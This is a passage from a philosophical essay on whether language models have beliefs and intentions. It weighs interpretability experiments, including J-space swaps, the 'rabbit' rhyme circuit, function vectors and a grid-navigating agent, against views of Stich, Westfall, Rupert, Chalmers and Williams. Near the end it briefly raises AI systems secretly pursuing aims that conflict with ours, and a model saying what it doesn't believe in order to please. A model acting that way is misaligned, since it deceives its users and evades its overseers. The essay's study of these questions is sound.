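A belief about France should be useful for answering more than one question. The researchers therefore made the same swap, from "France" to "China", in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words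 don't match the way it represents them.

The most interesting results for Stich's distinction come from tasks that did not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language a passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, its answer without the swap. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted in the Spanish. As with light from overhead, the model seems to have two representations of one fact, and only one of them is available for answering questions.

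Line length gave a similar result. To continue a text with lines of equal length, a model must keep track of how many characters it has written. The lens showed almost no numbers while the model did this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. Information about line length can evidently guide the model's writing as stored grammar guides our speech, and the model can make the same information available when a question requires it.

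The researchers also suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. At the strongest setting, the model answered almost none of the questions with an unspoken step correctly. It was about as good as before at classifying the sentiment of a sentence and answering ordinary multiple-choice questions. Its performance on math problems fell much less if it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results.

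### Which marks the experiment tests

The outside researchers Anthropic invited to respond mostly found the evidence strong (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Neel Nanda, who leads research on language model internals at Google DeepMind, says in the commentary that he replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but is not convinced of every detail of the account. On some of his prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the argument from depth may not hold for every model.

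The experiments give direct evidence about access, in the sense of availability for report and reasoning. They don't show that the model feels anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory in neuroscience, think that no further question about feeling will remain once we understand access in enough detail. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, remain very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness in language models. If Stich's mark requires felt awareness, the experiments haven't tested it.

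Integration is harder to show. The France experiment shows that many processes can use one state, but each question asks only for a fact about the country. Stich's mark also requires beliefs to combine. For example, the woman may believe that the surgery closes at noon and that it is now one o'clock, and conclude that nobody will answer. The best evidence of something like this comes from arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Each state seems to have led to the next, but only within a fixed calculation, not in reasoning that could have drawn on anything the model knew.

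In the commentary, Butlin and his co-authors distinguish a model that has only a *set* of accessible representations from one whose representations form a unified *stream*. In a set, each representation becomes available through its own mechanism and has little influence on the others, whereas a stream has shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how its contents affect the rest of the model. They find strong evidence for a set but only suggestive evidence for a stream. Stich described beliefs as forming an integrated subsystem, which is closer to a stream. So even if the study has established access, it leaves open whether these states are integrated in the way that beliefs are.

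A state with both marks need not be a belief. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared at the top of the lens's list, but that didn't give the model a belief about oranges. People can also report and reason from things they only imagine or suppose. These attitudes are especially hard to tell apart with the lens, because it lists words without showing how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might express a claim about spiders or just be a cluster of associated ideas. We would need separate tests to identify a state as an intention.

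In a couplet from the study, Sonnet 4.5 was given the line "The soldier marched into the night," and continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". As in the rabbit experiment, changing the planned ending also changed an earlier word. This is some evidence that a model can hold a planned ending in a form it is ready to put into words, but it is a single example. The researchers also didn't ask the model which word it was heading for, which they would need to do to show that it plans₁, in the sense modelled on Dennett's awareness₁. We also can't assume that "rabbit" was in the J-space of 3.5 Haiku, because that is an older model, which Lindsey and colleagues studied with a different tool.

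Even a fully accessible and integrated state might not be a state of the Assistant. Gurnee and colleagues found a J-space in a model before post-training, when it didn't favour any one character's point of view. Post-training changed this. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the post-trained model was still reading the message, but "pain" and "feels" for the earlier model. This is some reason to ascribe the post-trained model's J-space states to the Assistant in such cases. But if a text has several characters, a state can be available for the model to report without being what the Assistant thinks.

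### Westfall's plurality problem

Stich's marks were meant for beliefs, and they fit other states much less well. A stubborn man may be unaware of his stubbornness and doesn't use it as a premise, but it is still a personal state. People also have pains, moods, skills, preferences and character traits, as well as beliefs and desires. Westfall thinks that any account of personal states must explain why they are so varied, which he calls the *plurality problem*.

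One approach is to give each kind its own functional description. Fodor offers one for belief and David Velleman one for action. Peter Carruthers says conscious states are those the brain broadcasts to many of its systems, which is close to what Gurnee and colleagues looked for. But Westfall points out that even if all these accounts were correct, we would have only a long list of functional roles. The list might include every personal state and nothing else, yet not explain why these states are ours and others are not.

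Westfall's own view, which he calls *constructionism*, is that a psychological state is personal if it is of a kind found in everyday psychology. He adapts an idea from Brian Epstein's work on social facts. A piece of metal is a dime partly because of how the mint made it, but the mint can make dimes only because people accept certain rules about money. In Epstein's terms, how the mint made the coin *grounds* the fact that it is a dime, and our acceptance of the rules *anchors* them. Westfall thinks facts about our everyday psychology similarly anchor the distinction between personal and sub-personal. This would explain why personal states are so varied, since we understand one another through character, feelings and habits as well as through beliefs and desires.

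This explains the variety, but it may seem to make what belongs to us depend too much on how we think about ourselves. A headache would surely be mine even if nobody had the idea of a headache. Westfall could answer that only the headache's classification as personal depends on everyday psychology, and that the headache itself exists regardless, just as the metal in a dime exists whatever anyone thinks about money. He accepts that the classification might vary between cultures if their everyday psychologies differed deeply enough, say if one had no place for beliefs. His view seems hard to reconcile with the idea that the distinction marks a deep division in nature.

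Plans and intentions are clearly part of everyday psychology, so under constructionism they are personal. But knowing which kinds of state are personal doesn't settle which inner states belong to those kinds. Like a report of how the mint made a coin, the rhyme experiment would settle whether the model has a plan only if we already knew what makes something a plan. Everyday psychology developed around people and animals, and it may have no rule for a process that selects a rhyme and ends with the text.

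### Rupert's case against a personal level

Rupert rejects the assumption that there are personal states to sort. He thinks philosophers misdescribe cognitive science when they say that it looks for the mechanisms beneath a separate layer of personal facts. The best models of how people remember, perceive and decide don't contain such a layer. A representation of the current task and a fading trace of a sound can appear in the same model and affect each other directly. If the personal level explained something that the mechanisms didn't, we would expect successful models to need it, and they don't. Rupert still thinks there is a self, which he identifies with the cognitive system, a collection of mechanisms that work together to produce intelligent behaviour.

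The J-space seems to fit this picture quite well. Its directions run through the same units as the rest of the model's activity. They stand out because they affect other processes more strongly and widely. In the middle layers, for example, the next processing step amplifies them about ten times as much as it amplifies random directions. On Rupert's view, we could accept this without saying that the J-space belongs to a higher level than the mechanism that tracks line length.

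Defenders of the personal level can reply that psychologists rely on it to set up their experiments. Baddeley and Hitch's volunteers, for example, had to understand the instructions and try to follow them. But Rupert can agree that whole people do these things and still deny that a separate layer of states explains how they do them. A stronger reply is that something may be real without appearing in a particular science. Metallurgists can explain everything about the metal in a dime without mentioning money, but the dime is still money. Westfall could accept Rupert's description of cognitive science and keep the personal/sub-personal distinction, because he thinks it comes from everyday psychology. Hornsby would add that models of this kind were never meant to give anyone's reasons.

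If Rupert is right, we shouldn't treat "the model plans the line" as a claim about a further, higher-level fact that the circuit might or might not produce, so no bridging premise is needed to connect the levels. We can still ask how early the model represents the ending, how much of the line that representation shapes, and whether the model can report the ending or abandon it when the text changes. Once we knew all this, any remaining dispute would be about which arrangements of mechanisms to call a plan.

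How the rhyme circuit connects to the rest of the system would also matter. Because Rupert identifies the self with mechanisms that work together, he could treat a circuit that contributes to many kinds of intelligent behaviour differently from one that only completes couplets. We can't tell from the "rabbit" experiment which kind Haiku has, because Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit only on verse.

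## Arguments from a mechanism to an intention

To conclude from the rhyme circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku intends something, we have to get from a state inside the model to an intention of the model. The usual argument has this form:

1. The model has an inner state with properties F.
2. Any inner state with properties F is an intention of the system that contains it.
3. So the model has an intention.

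F lists the properties of intentions, including what they do. Experiments on the model can show that one of its states has these properties, but not that every state with them is an intention, because to check that we would already need to know which systems have intentions. Line 2 is therefore a bridging premise, and the argument is only as strong as our reasons for accepting it.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, find the same reasoning in research on whether language models have beliefs and desires, and call it the "Common-Sense Methodology". In their version, each attitude has its own list of conditions, and a state counts as an intention only if it meets the list for intentions but neither the list for beliefs nor the list for desires. Without this restriction, a state could count as both a belief and an intention.

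### Identity and underpinning

Some philosophers get the bridging premise from a general theory of mind. Lycan and Fodor, for example, identify beliefs with functional or computational states. If they are right and intentions are such states too, then finding the state that F describes would be finding the intention, and a system without any such state would have no intentions.

Martin Davies makes the weaker claim that when a person has a thought, a state inside her with the same content *underpins* it. He doesn't say that the thought is that state. His claim also only lets us infer the inner state from the thought, while the argument above needs the reverse inference. Similarly, anyone who can whistle has lungs, but an X-ray showing that a woman has lungs doesn't show that she can whistle.

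Davies's claim is more useful for showing that a system lacks a thought than that it has one. If the claim holds for plans, it explains why Gemma-2-2B's improvising is evidence that it had not planned "habit" from the start. To argue from "rabbit" to a plan in Haiku, we would need the converse, that whenever a system contains a state with a certain content, the system has a thought with that content. The converse is false as it stands, because a man's visual system can represent light as coming from overhead while he believes that the lamp is on the floor. We would have to add that the state plays the right role in the system, and we would again need a list like F to say what that role is.

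So whether we start from identity or from underpinning, the argument depends on what we put on the list. (Hornsby and McDowell would reject the premise whatever was on it.)

### From concepts to attitudes

Researchers often find features that show which concepts are active in a model, but Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* why this is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We need to know the whole proposition and the model's attitude to it. A system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. Chalmers calls the attempt to find out a system's attitudes *propositional interpretability*, and he includes intention among the attitudes. For example, when he intends to eat lunch soon, he stands in the relation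 of intending to the proposition "I eat lunch soon".

By this standard, the "rabbit" feature represents only a concept. The relevant proposition is that the line ends with "rabbit", and Lindsey and colleagues found no feature that represents it. The "rabbit" feature might also be active at the line break in a model told to avoid the word. If the model's state does have this proposition as its content, that is because of where the feature is active and what it then causes. Those same facts must also determine whether the state is an intention or some other attitude.

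Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, by which he means building a system that records an AI's most relevant attitudes as they change. Such a log might contain the entry "intends that the line end with 'rabbit'". A program could fill in the words after "intends" by reading features and their effects. To choose "intends", its designers would need a rule for telling intentions from other attitudes, and that rule would be a bridging premise.

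He compares the project with a problem that David Lewis set in 1974. Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and want to work out what he believes, desires and means. Davidson had set a similar problem a year earlier, but he allowed the interpreter to know only how the person behaves. Lewis's interpreter knows every fact about Karl's brain but still has to interpret him, and Lewis lets her use what she knows about persons in general to do so. We have no comparable knowledge about language models in general, and knowing more about one model's activity does not supply it.

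Chalmers avoids some of this difficulty by suggesting that we may need *generalized propositional attitudes*, which don't require a mind. He says that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for it to be 70. In this sense, Haiku can easily have the goal of ending a line with "rabbit". Chalmers presents this as a project of designing new concepts, which may turn out to explain AI systems better than the old ones. But a thermostat doesn't intend to warm the room in the way the woman intends to ring her dentist. If we weaken the attitude until thermostats have it, few people would dispute that Haiku has it too, but that is a weaker claim than statement 4, that Claude intends to end the line with "rabbit".

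### Representations and dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) say that to have beliefs, desires and intentions, a system needs both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They are confident that language models meet the first requirement but undecided about the second.

Goldstein and Levinstein draw their conditions for representation from rival theories. A representation should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from some process of selection. One of their main examples is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could tell from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate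 of 1.7%. This alone doesn't show that the model represents the board, since a powerful enough probe could work out the position from a stored list of moves. So the researchers edited the activity to change a square, and the model's choice of moves changed to fit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the rhyme circuit as further evidence that representations in language models cause behaviour.

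This shows that the model has a representation of "rabbit" that affects what it does, but not yet that it has an intention. On one traditional view, stated by Robert Stalnaker, someone who desires an outcome is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true, so we would expect her to use different means in different circumstances. The rhyme experiment provides a little evidence of this, since lines about moonlight and lines about carrots led to the same word. But the researchers had injected that word, and the model could act on it only by writing a line of verse.

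Goldstein and Levinstein look for richer behaviour in games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to make higher offers after it had played the other role, whereas the GPT-4 version did not change its offers. Software agents provide better evidence, because they work towards a goal, changing their methods as needed, over a much longer stretch than one couplet. They break a programming task into parts, often write out a list of steps, follow it, run tests, and try something else when a step fails.

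They mention three complications. The agent's goals come from the user, its memory is blank at the start of each session, and its behaviour may result from competing influences rather than a unified set of goals. The first two seem minor to me. An employee who books a flight at her manager's request still intends to book it. So does a man with amnesia who will have forgotten the flight by tomorrow. The third is more serious. If a slight change in the wording of a request makes the agent pursue a different goal, it is hard to say what it was trying to achieve.

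Goldstein and Levinstein agree that this instability is potentially the most serious threat to their case. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a session spent playing chess has no desires about poetry. This fits the earlier suggestion that the plan in the couplet, if there is one, belongs to the conversation and not to the network. The second is that the model has a constant aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. But a wish to please could explain almost anything the model wrote, so it does little to explain why the model wrote "rabbit".

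They also say that questions about representation are primarily about the language model, and questions about action are about the chatbot built on it, though they move freely between the two. Doing so is risky in the case of the couplet, because the bridging premise ascribes the intention to "the system that contains" the state. If the state is in the network and the actions are the Assistant's, the evidence about the state and the evidence about the actions may concern different subjects.

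### Williams's five marks of intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams has supplied a list for intentions in particular. His paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* draws largely on Michael Bratman's work on planning, and he explains it in an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#26 Iwan Williams*. He discusses five marks:

- *Directive function.* An intention has the job of making the world fit its content, whereas a belief has the job of fitting the world. If the woman believes that her appointment is on Tuesday and the card says Thursday, she should change her mind. If she intends to move it to Friday and it is still on Thursday, she should ring the surgery.
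- *Distality.* An intention can concern something far off, such as retiring at sixty-five.
- *Abstraction.* It can leave the details open. Someone who intends to find a well-paid job needn't have decided which job.
- *Commitment.* It settles which of several options to pursue, fits with the person's other intentions, and lasts unless she has a reason to reconsider.
- *Planning.* It shapes later decisions, because she has to find means to her end and rule out whatever would conflict with it.

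Williams doesn't claim that these marks define intention or that everyone accepts them. He thinks a state may have only some of them, or have them to a degree, and that we may then have no clear answer to whether it is an intention.

He applies the marks to two kinds of representation. The first is the *function vector*. Given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will probably continue with "down". Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a compact pattern of activity, the function vector, carries the task from the examples to the answer. They could extract this pattern and add it to the model's activity in a different context. For example, adding the vector for opposites while the model processes the single word "common", with no examples before it, makes the model write "rare". So the vector seems both to represent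 the task of giving an opposite and to make the model do it.

Williams's other candidate is the *output feature*, which promotes a particular output, such as "rabbit" in the couplet. His verdict on both candidates is mixed. In the abstract on his PhilPeople page, *Iwan Williams*, he writes that models have representations that resemble human intentions in many, "perhaps surprising" respects but differ from them in important ways. In the interview he says that these representations do worst on commitment.

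### Is "rabbit" an intention?

Whether the "rabbit" feature has a *directive function* depends on what we mean by "function". In Cummins's causal sense, the feature clearly has the function of helping to end the line with "rabbit". But philosophers also use the word for what a thing is supposed to do given its history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive. Williams points out that in this historical sense, the answer depends on how developers trained the model. Some training has the model generate text and adjusts the model according to the results, while other training only has it predict existing text.

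This makes the couplet a awkward case, because in pre-training a network learns to predict verse that other people have written. When it reaches the end of a first line, an active "rabbit" feature helps it predict how the poet will finish the second. The feature then functions as a belief, because if the printed line ends in "habit", the prediction was wrong and training corrects the network. When the same network writes, its predictions become the text, so predicting that the line will end in "rabbit" tends to make it end that way. The prediction would even raise the probability of "like", since poets who intend to end on "rabbit" choose words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues would then have found a representation of what a poet is about to do, which happens to produce the poem.

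Later training could have given the feature a directive function, because developers usually reward an assistant for text that it has written itself. The experiment doesn't show when the rhyme circuit developed. Researchers might still learn something by replacing the first few words of the line with others that make "rabbit" a less likely but still possible ending. A feature that only forecasts the ending should weaken as that ending becomes less likely. If the model instead steered the line back to "rabbit", we would have more reason to say that the feature's function is to bring about that ending.

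*Distality* is easier to assess. The feature is active at the line break, and the word comes at the end of a seven-word line. According to Friedman and Duede, Williams has evidence of output features and function vectors that concern something at least ten tokens ahead. That is much less far ahead than a plan to retire reaches, but it is about as far as a couplet requires. Nothing in the argument suggests that models could never represent anything more remote.

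The state is also somewhat abstract. Very many lines end with "rabbit", and the feature doesn't determine which of them the model will write. It may not even determine the word, since one injected line ended with "hare". Function vectors seem more abstract, because the one for opposites doesn't specify any word. But *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that the vectors for a single concept were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost nothing in common, when they came from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. It also found more stable representations, which it calls concept vectors. A model might therefore use one state to give opposites in a list and a different state to pick them out in a quiz. Either state could still have an abstract content, but it is harder to say that one of them is the model's intention to give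 opposites.

*Commitment* is hard to establish because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and an intention should settle on one of them. If both words keep influencing what the model writes, they look more like competing desires than like an intention and a rejected alternative.

Friedman and Duede reply that people often plan with a Plan B in mind. We may choose one way of reaching a goal partly because it would let us switch to another, so the alternative influences what we do even though we have settled on Plan A. They are right about people, so a second active ending doesn't rule out commitment. Whether "habit" is Haiku's Plan B depends on how it affects the line. We would expect the model to use a fallback only when its first choice has failed, but to use a competing option sometimes even when nothing has gone wrong. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the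 model ended its line with "habit", which fits both descriptions. To tell them apart, we could let the model write the line many times without interference and see how often it ends in "habit", and whether the early words keep both endings possible.

Commitment also involves stability, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about that because the line ends within a few words and the model has no opportunity to reconsider.

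The mark of *planning* has two parts. First, an intention should lead to suitable means, and the route from "rabbit" through the features for comparisons to "like" is a good candidate for this. Second, an intention should exclude incompatible ones. A single line gives us no other intentions to exclude, so we would need a longer poem to test this. Todd and colleagues could to some extent add two function vectors together and get the model to perform a more complex task, which shows that such states can combine. But the woman's intention to ring at nine rules out a nine o'clock meeting rather than combining with it into a compromise. Addition therefore seems a better model of how desires pull against each other than of how intentions exclude each other.

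### How long the list should be

The "rabbit" feature, then, has some of Williams's five marks, but nobody has shown that it has the rest. If F includes all five at full strength, the bridging premise is fairly plausible, since a state with all of them would do nearly everything we expect of an intention. But we can't apply the premise to Haiku, because the evidence about commitment is doubtful and there is no evidence about ruling out other intentions. If F includes only directive function in the causal sense, the "rabbit" feature has F, but so does the setting on a thermostat, and we have no reason to accept the premise.

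Every version of the argument faces this trade-off. Adding a mark to the list makes the premise easier to believe but gives the experimenters more to show. Further experiments could still show that some model has a state with all five marks. But because of the trade-off, we should distrust an argument whose list contains only what the researchers happened to find.

How much we should demand may also depend on why we are asking. Williams gives two reasons to care whether a model has intentions. The first is that, on a traditional view, to assert something is to speak with the intention of making the hearer believe it, so whether chatbots make assertions depends on whether they have intentions. The second is that AI systems may secretly pursue aims that conflict with ours. Given that worry, a state that steers the model towards a harmful outcome would be alarming even if it lacked one or two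 marks of intention. Intentions also matter in debates about art, where philosophers often deny that AI models can be authors on the grounds that they lack intentions. In the abstract of *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, Williams, Nina Rajcic and others distinguish three kinds of intention that authorship might require, and say that some models may have all three. People who mean different things by "intention" may therefore reach different answers about the same model without disagreeing about the facts.

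### Can we do without behaviour?

Friedman and Duede think the whole method is too fragile. Their best argument concerns the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent, reasoning and acting on that assumption in court, while privately believing he is guilty. Bratman, from whom they take the distinction, holds that acceptance varies with what is at stake, but belief responds to evidence and stays the same across settings.

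Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting a representation as a belief. It should usually be accurate, cohere with other representations, occur across different domains, and guide what the system does. The barrister's acceptance guides her speech, coheres with the rest of her case and may well be true. It is less clear that it occurs across domains, but a state could easily meet all four criteria in the settings researchers have tried and still be an acceptance. Friedman and Duede add that the probes researchers use are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones might be detecting truth, what experts widely believe, or what it is reasonable to say. To find out whether the barrister believes in her client, we would listen to what she says to her husband at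 dinner. Friedman and Duede conclude that we have to observe a model's behaviour across many contexts before we can say what is going on inside it.

The objection applies beyond their example, including to intentions. One day in court can't show whether a barrister believes a claim or only accepts it for the case. Similarly, a single experiment on couplets can't distinguish an intention from a state that guides the text without being anyone's aim, such as a forecast of what a poet will write.

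Goldstein and Levinstein appear to hold the opposite view. They concede that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but point out that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". They expect that as we learn more about what models' representations do, it will become clearer whether models have beliefs and desires. They make this claim only on behalf of *representationalists*, who think that having a mental state is having an inner representation with the right role. *Interpretationists*, who think that we ascribe mental states to make the best sense of behaviour, would still need to know how the system acts.

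Researchers with "perfect" access to a model can read off the exact number for every unit's activity and still miss the features that matter. More fundamentally, a state's role includes what it would do in other circumstances, which we can't observe by examining a single run more closely. Friedman and Duede borrow an example from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own.

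But researchers can vary the context and still study mechanisms. Friedman and Duede list four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the wording of the request, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Researchers could change any of these and record the model's inner states each time. For the barrister, this would be like recording her brain in court and again at dinner. If the state that guides her speech in court is absent at dinner, we have learned that it isn't a belief, perhaps before she has said anything about the case. The acceptance problem shows that researchers need to study more contexts, but it doesn't settle whether they should look at outputs, inner states or both. Friedman and Duede accept that mechanistic research is worth doing, though they expect it to provide the smaller part of the explanation.

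Behaviour can also be ambiguous evidence of intention. Someone who fails to reach a place may not have been trying to get there, or may have misread the map. To separate inability from unwillingness, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to estimate a model's capabilities, then measures how far the model uses them on the full task. This doesn't show what the model took its situation to be.

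### An agent on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to find that out by combining both kinds of evidence. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text grid that showed the model's position, the walls and a goal square. At each turn the model reasoned in writing and then moved one square up, down, left or right. The 300 grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from completely open to maze-like. The model made ten attempts at each grid, and each attempt was limited to one and a half times the number of moves in the shortest route.

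The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as drifting towards the top right corner. It could also handle a subgoal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

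With the door gone and the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't fully suppress this association. In Williams's terms this is weak commitment, because an option that serves no purpose still has some influence on what the model does.

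The researchers next trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The better probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls. Arghal and colleagues call these reconstructions *cognitive maps* and treat them as the agent's beliefs about where things are.

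This let them check whether a bad move was reasonable given a bad map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, about 58% on average were optimal on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures come from poor information and not from a lack of goal-directedness, a conclusion that required both the record of moves and the maps. Some of these matches would occur by chance, however, because one or two of the four possible moves are usually optimal on any map. In most conditions the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstruction, the reverse of what we would expect if the reconstruction were what the model believed. The researchers attribute this to the probe forcing a blurred representation into one exact position. When they allowed several candidate positions, the moves fitted better, though a more permissive standard is presumably also easier to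 meet.

The researchers also looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity recorded before the model reasoned, and 66.5% of the time from activity recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Using the earlier activity, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But guessing is a very low standard for a path through a grid, because routes often continue in a straight line and a decoder could sometimes get five moves right from only the rough direction of the goal. The result is good evidence that the model's activity contains information about where it will go, but weaker evidence that it represents a sequence of steps.

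The study's weakest evidence is about causes, which is where the rhyme experiment's evidence is strongest. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. At the positions where they had read the maps with probes, changing a single layer had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing everything at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid. Ma and Rui got a similar result with Qwen3-32B.

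So the maps may carry information about the goal square without directing the model towards it. Even a perfect map would show only where the model takes the goal to be, and someone can know where a place is without intending to go there. The model's moves suggest that it is trying to reach the square, but we don't yet know which of its inner states produces them. To support line 1 of the argument for an intention, researchers would have to find a state that represents the goal, change it while leaving the rest of the map alone, and see whether the model heads for a different square.
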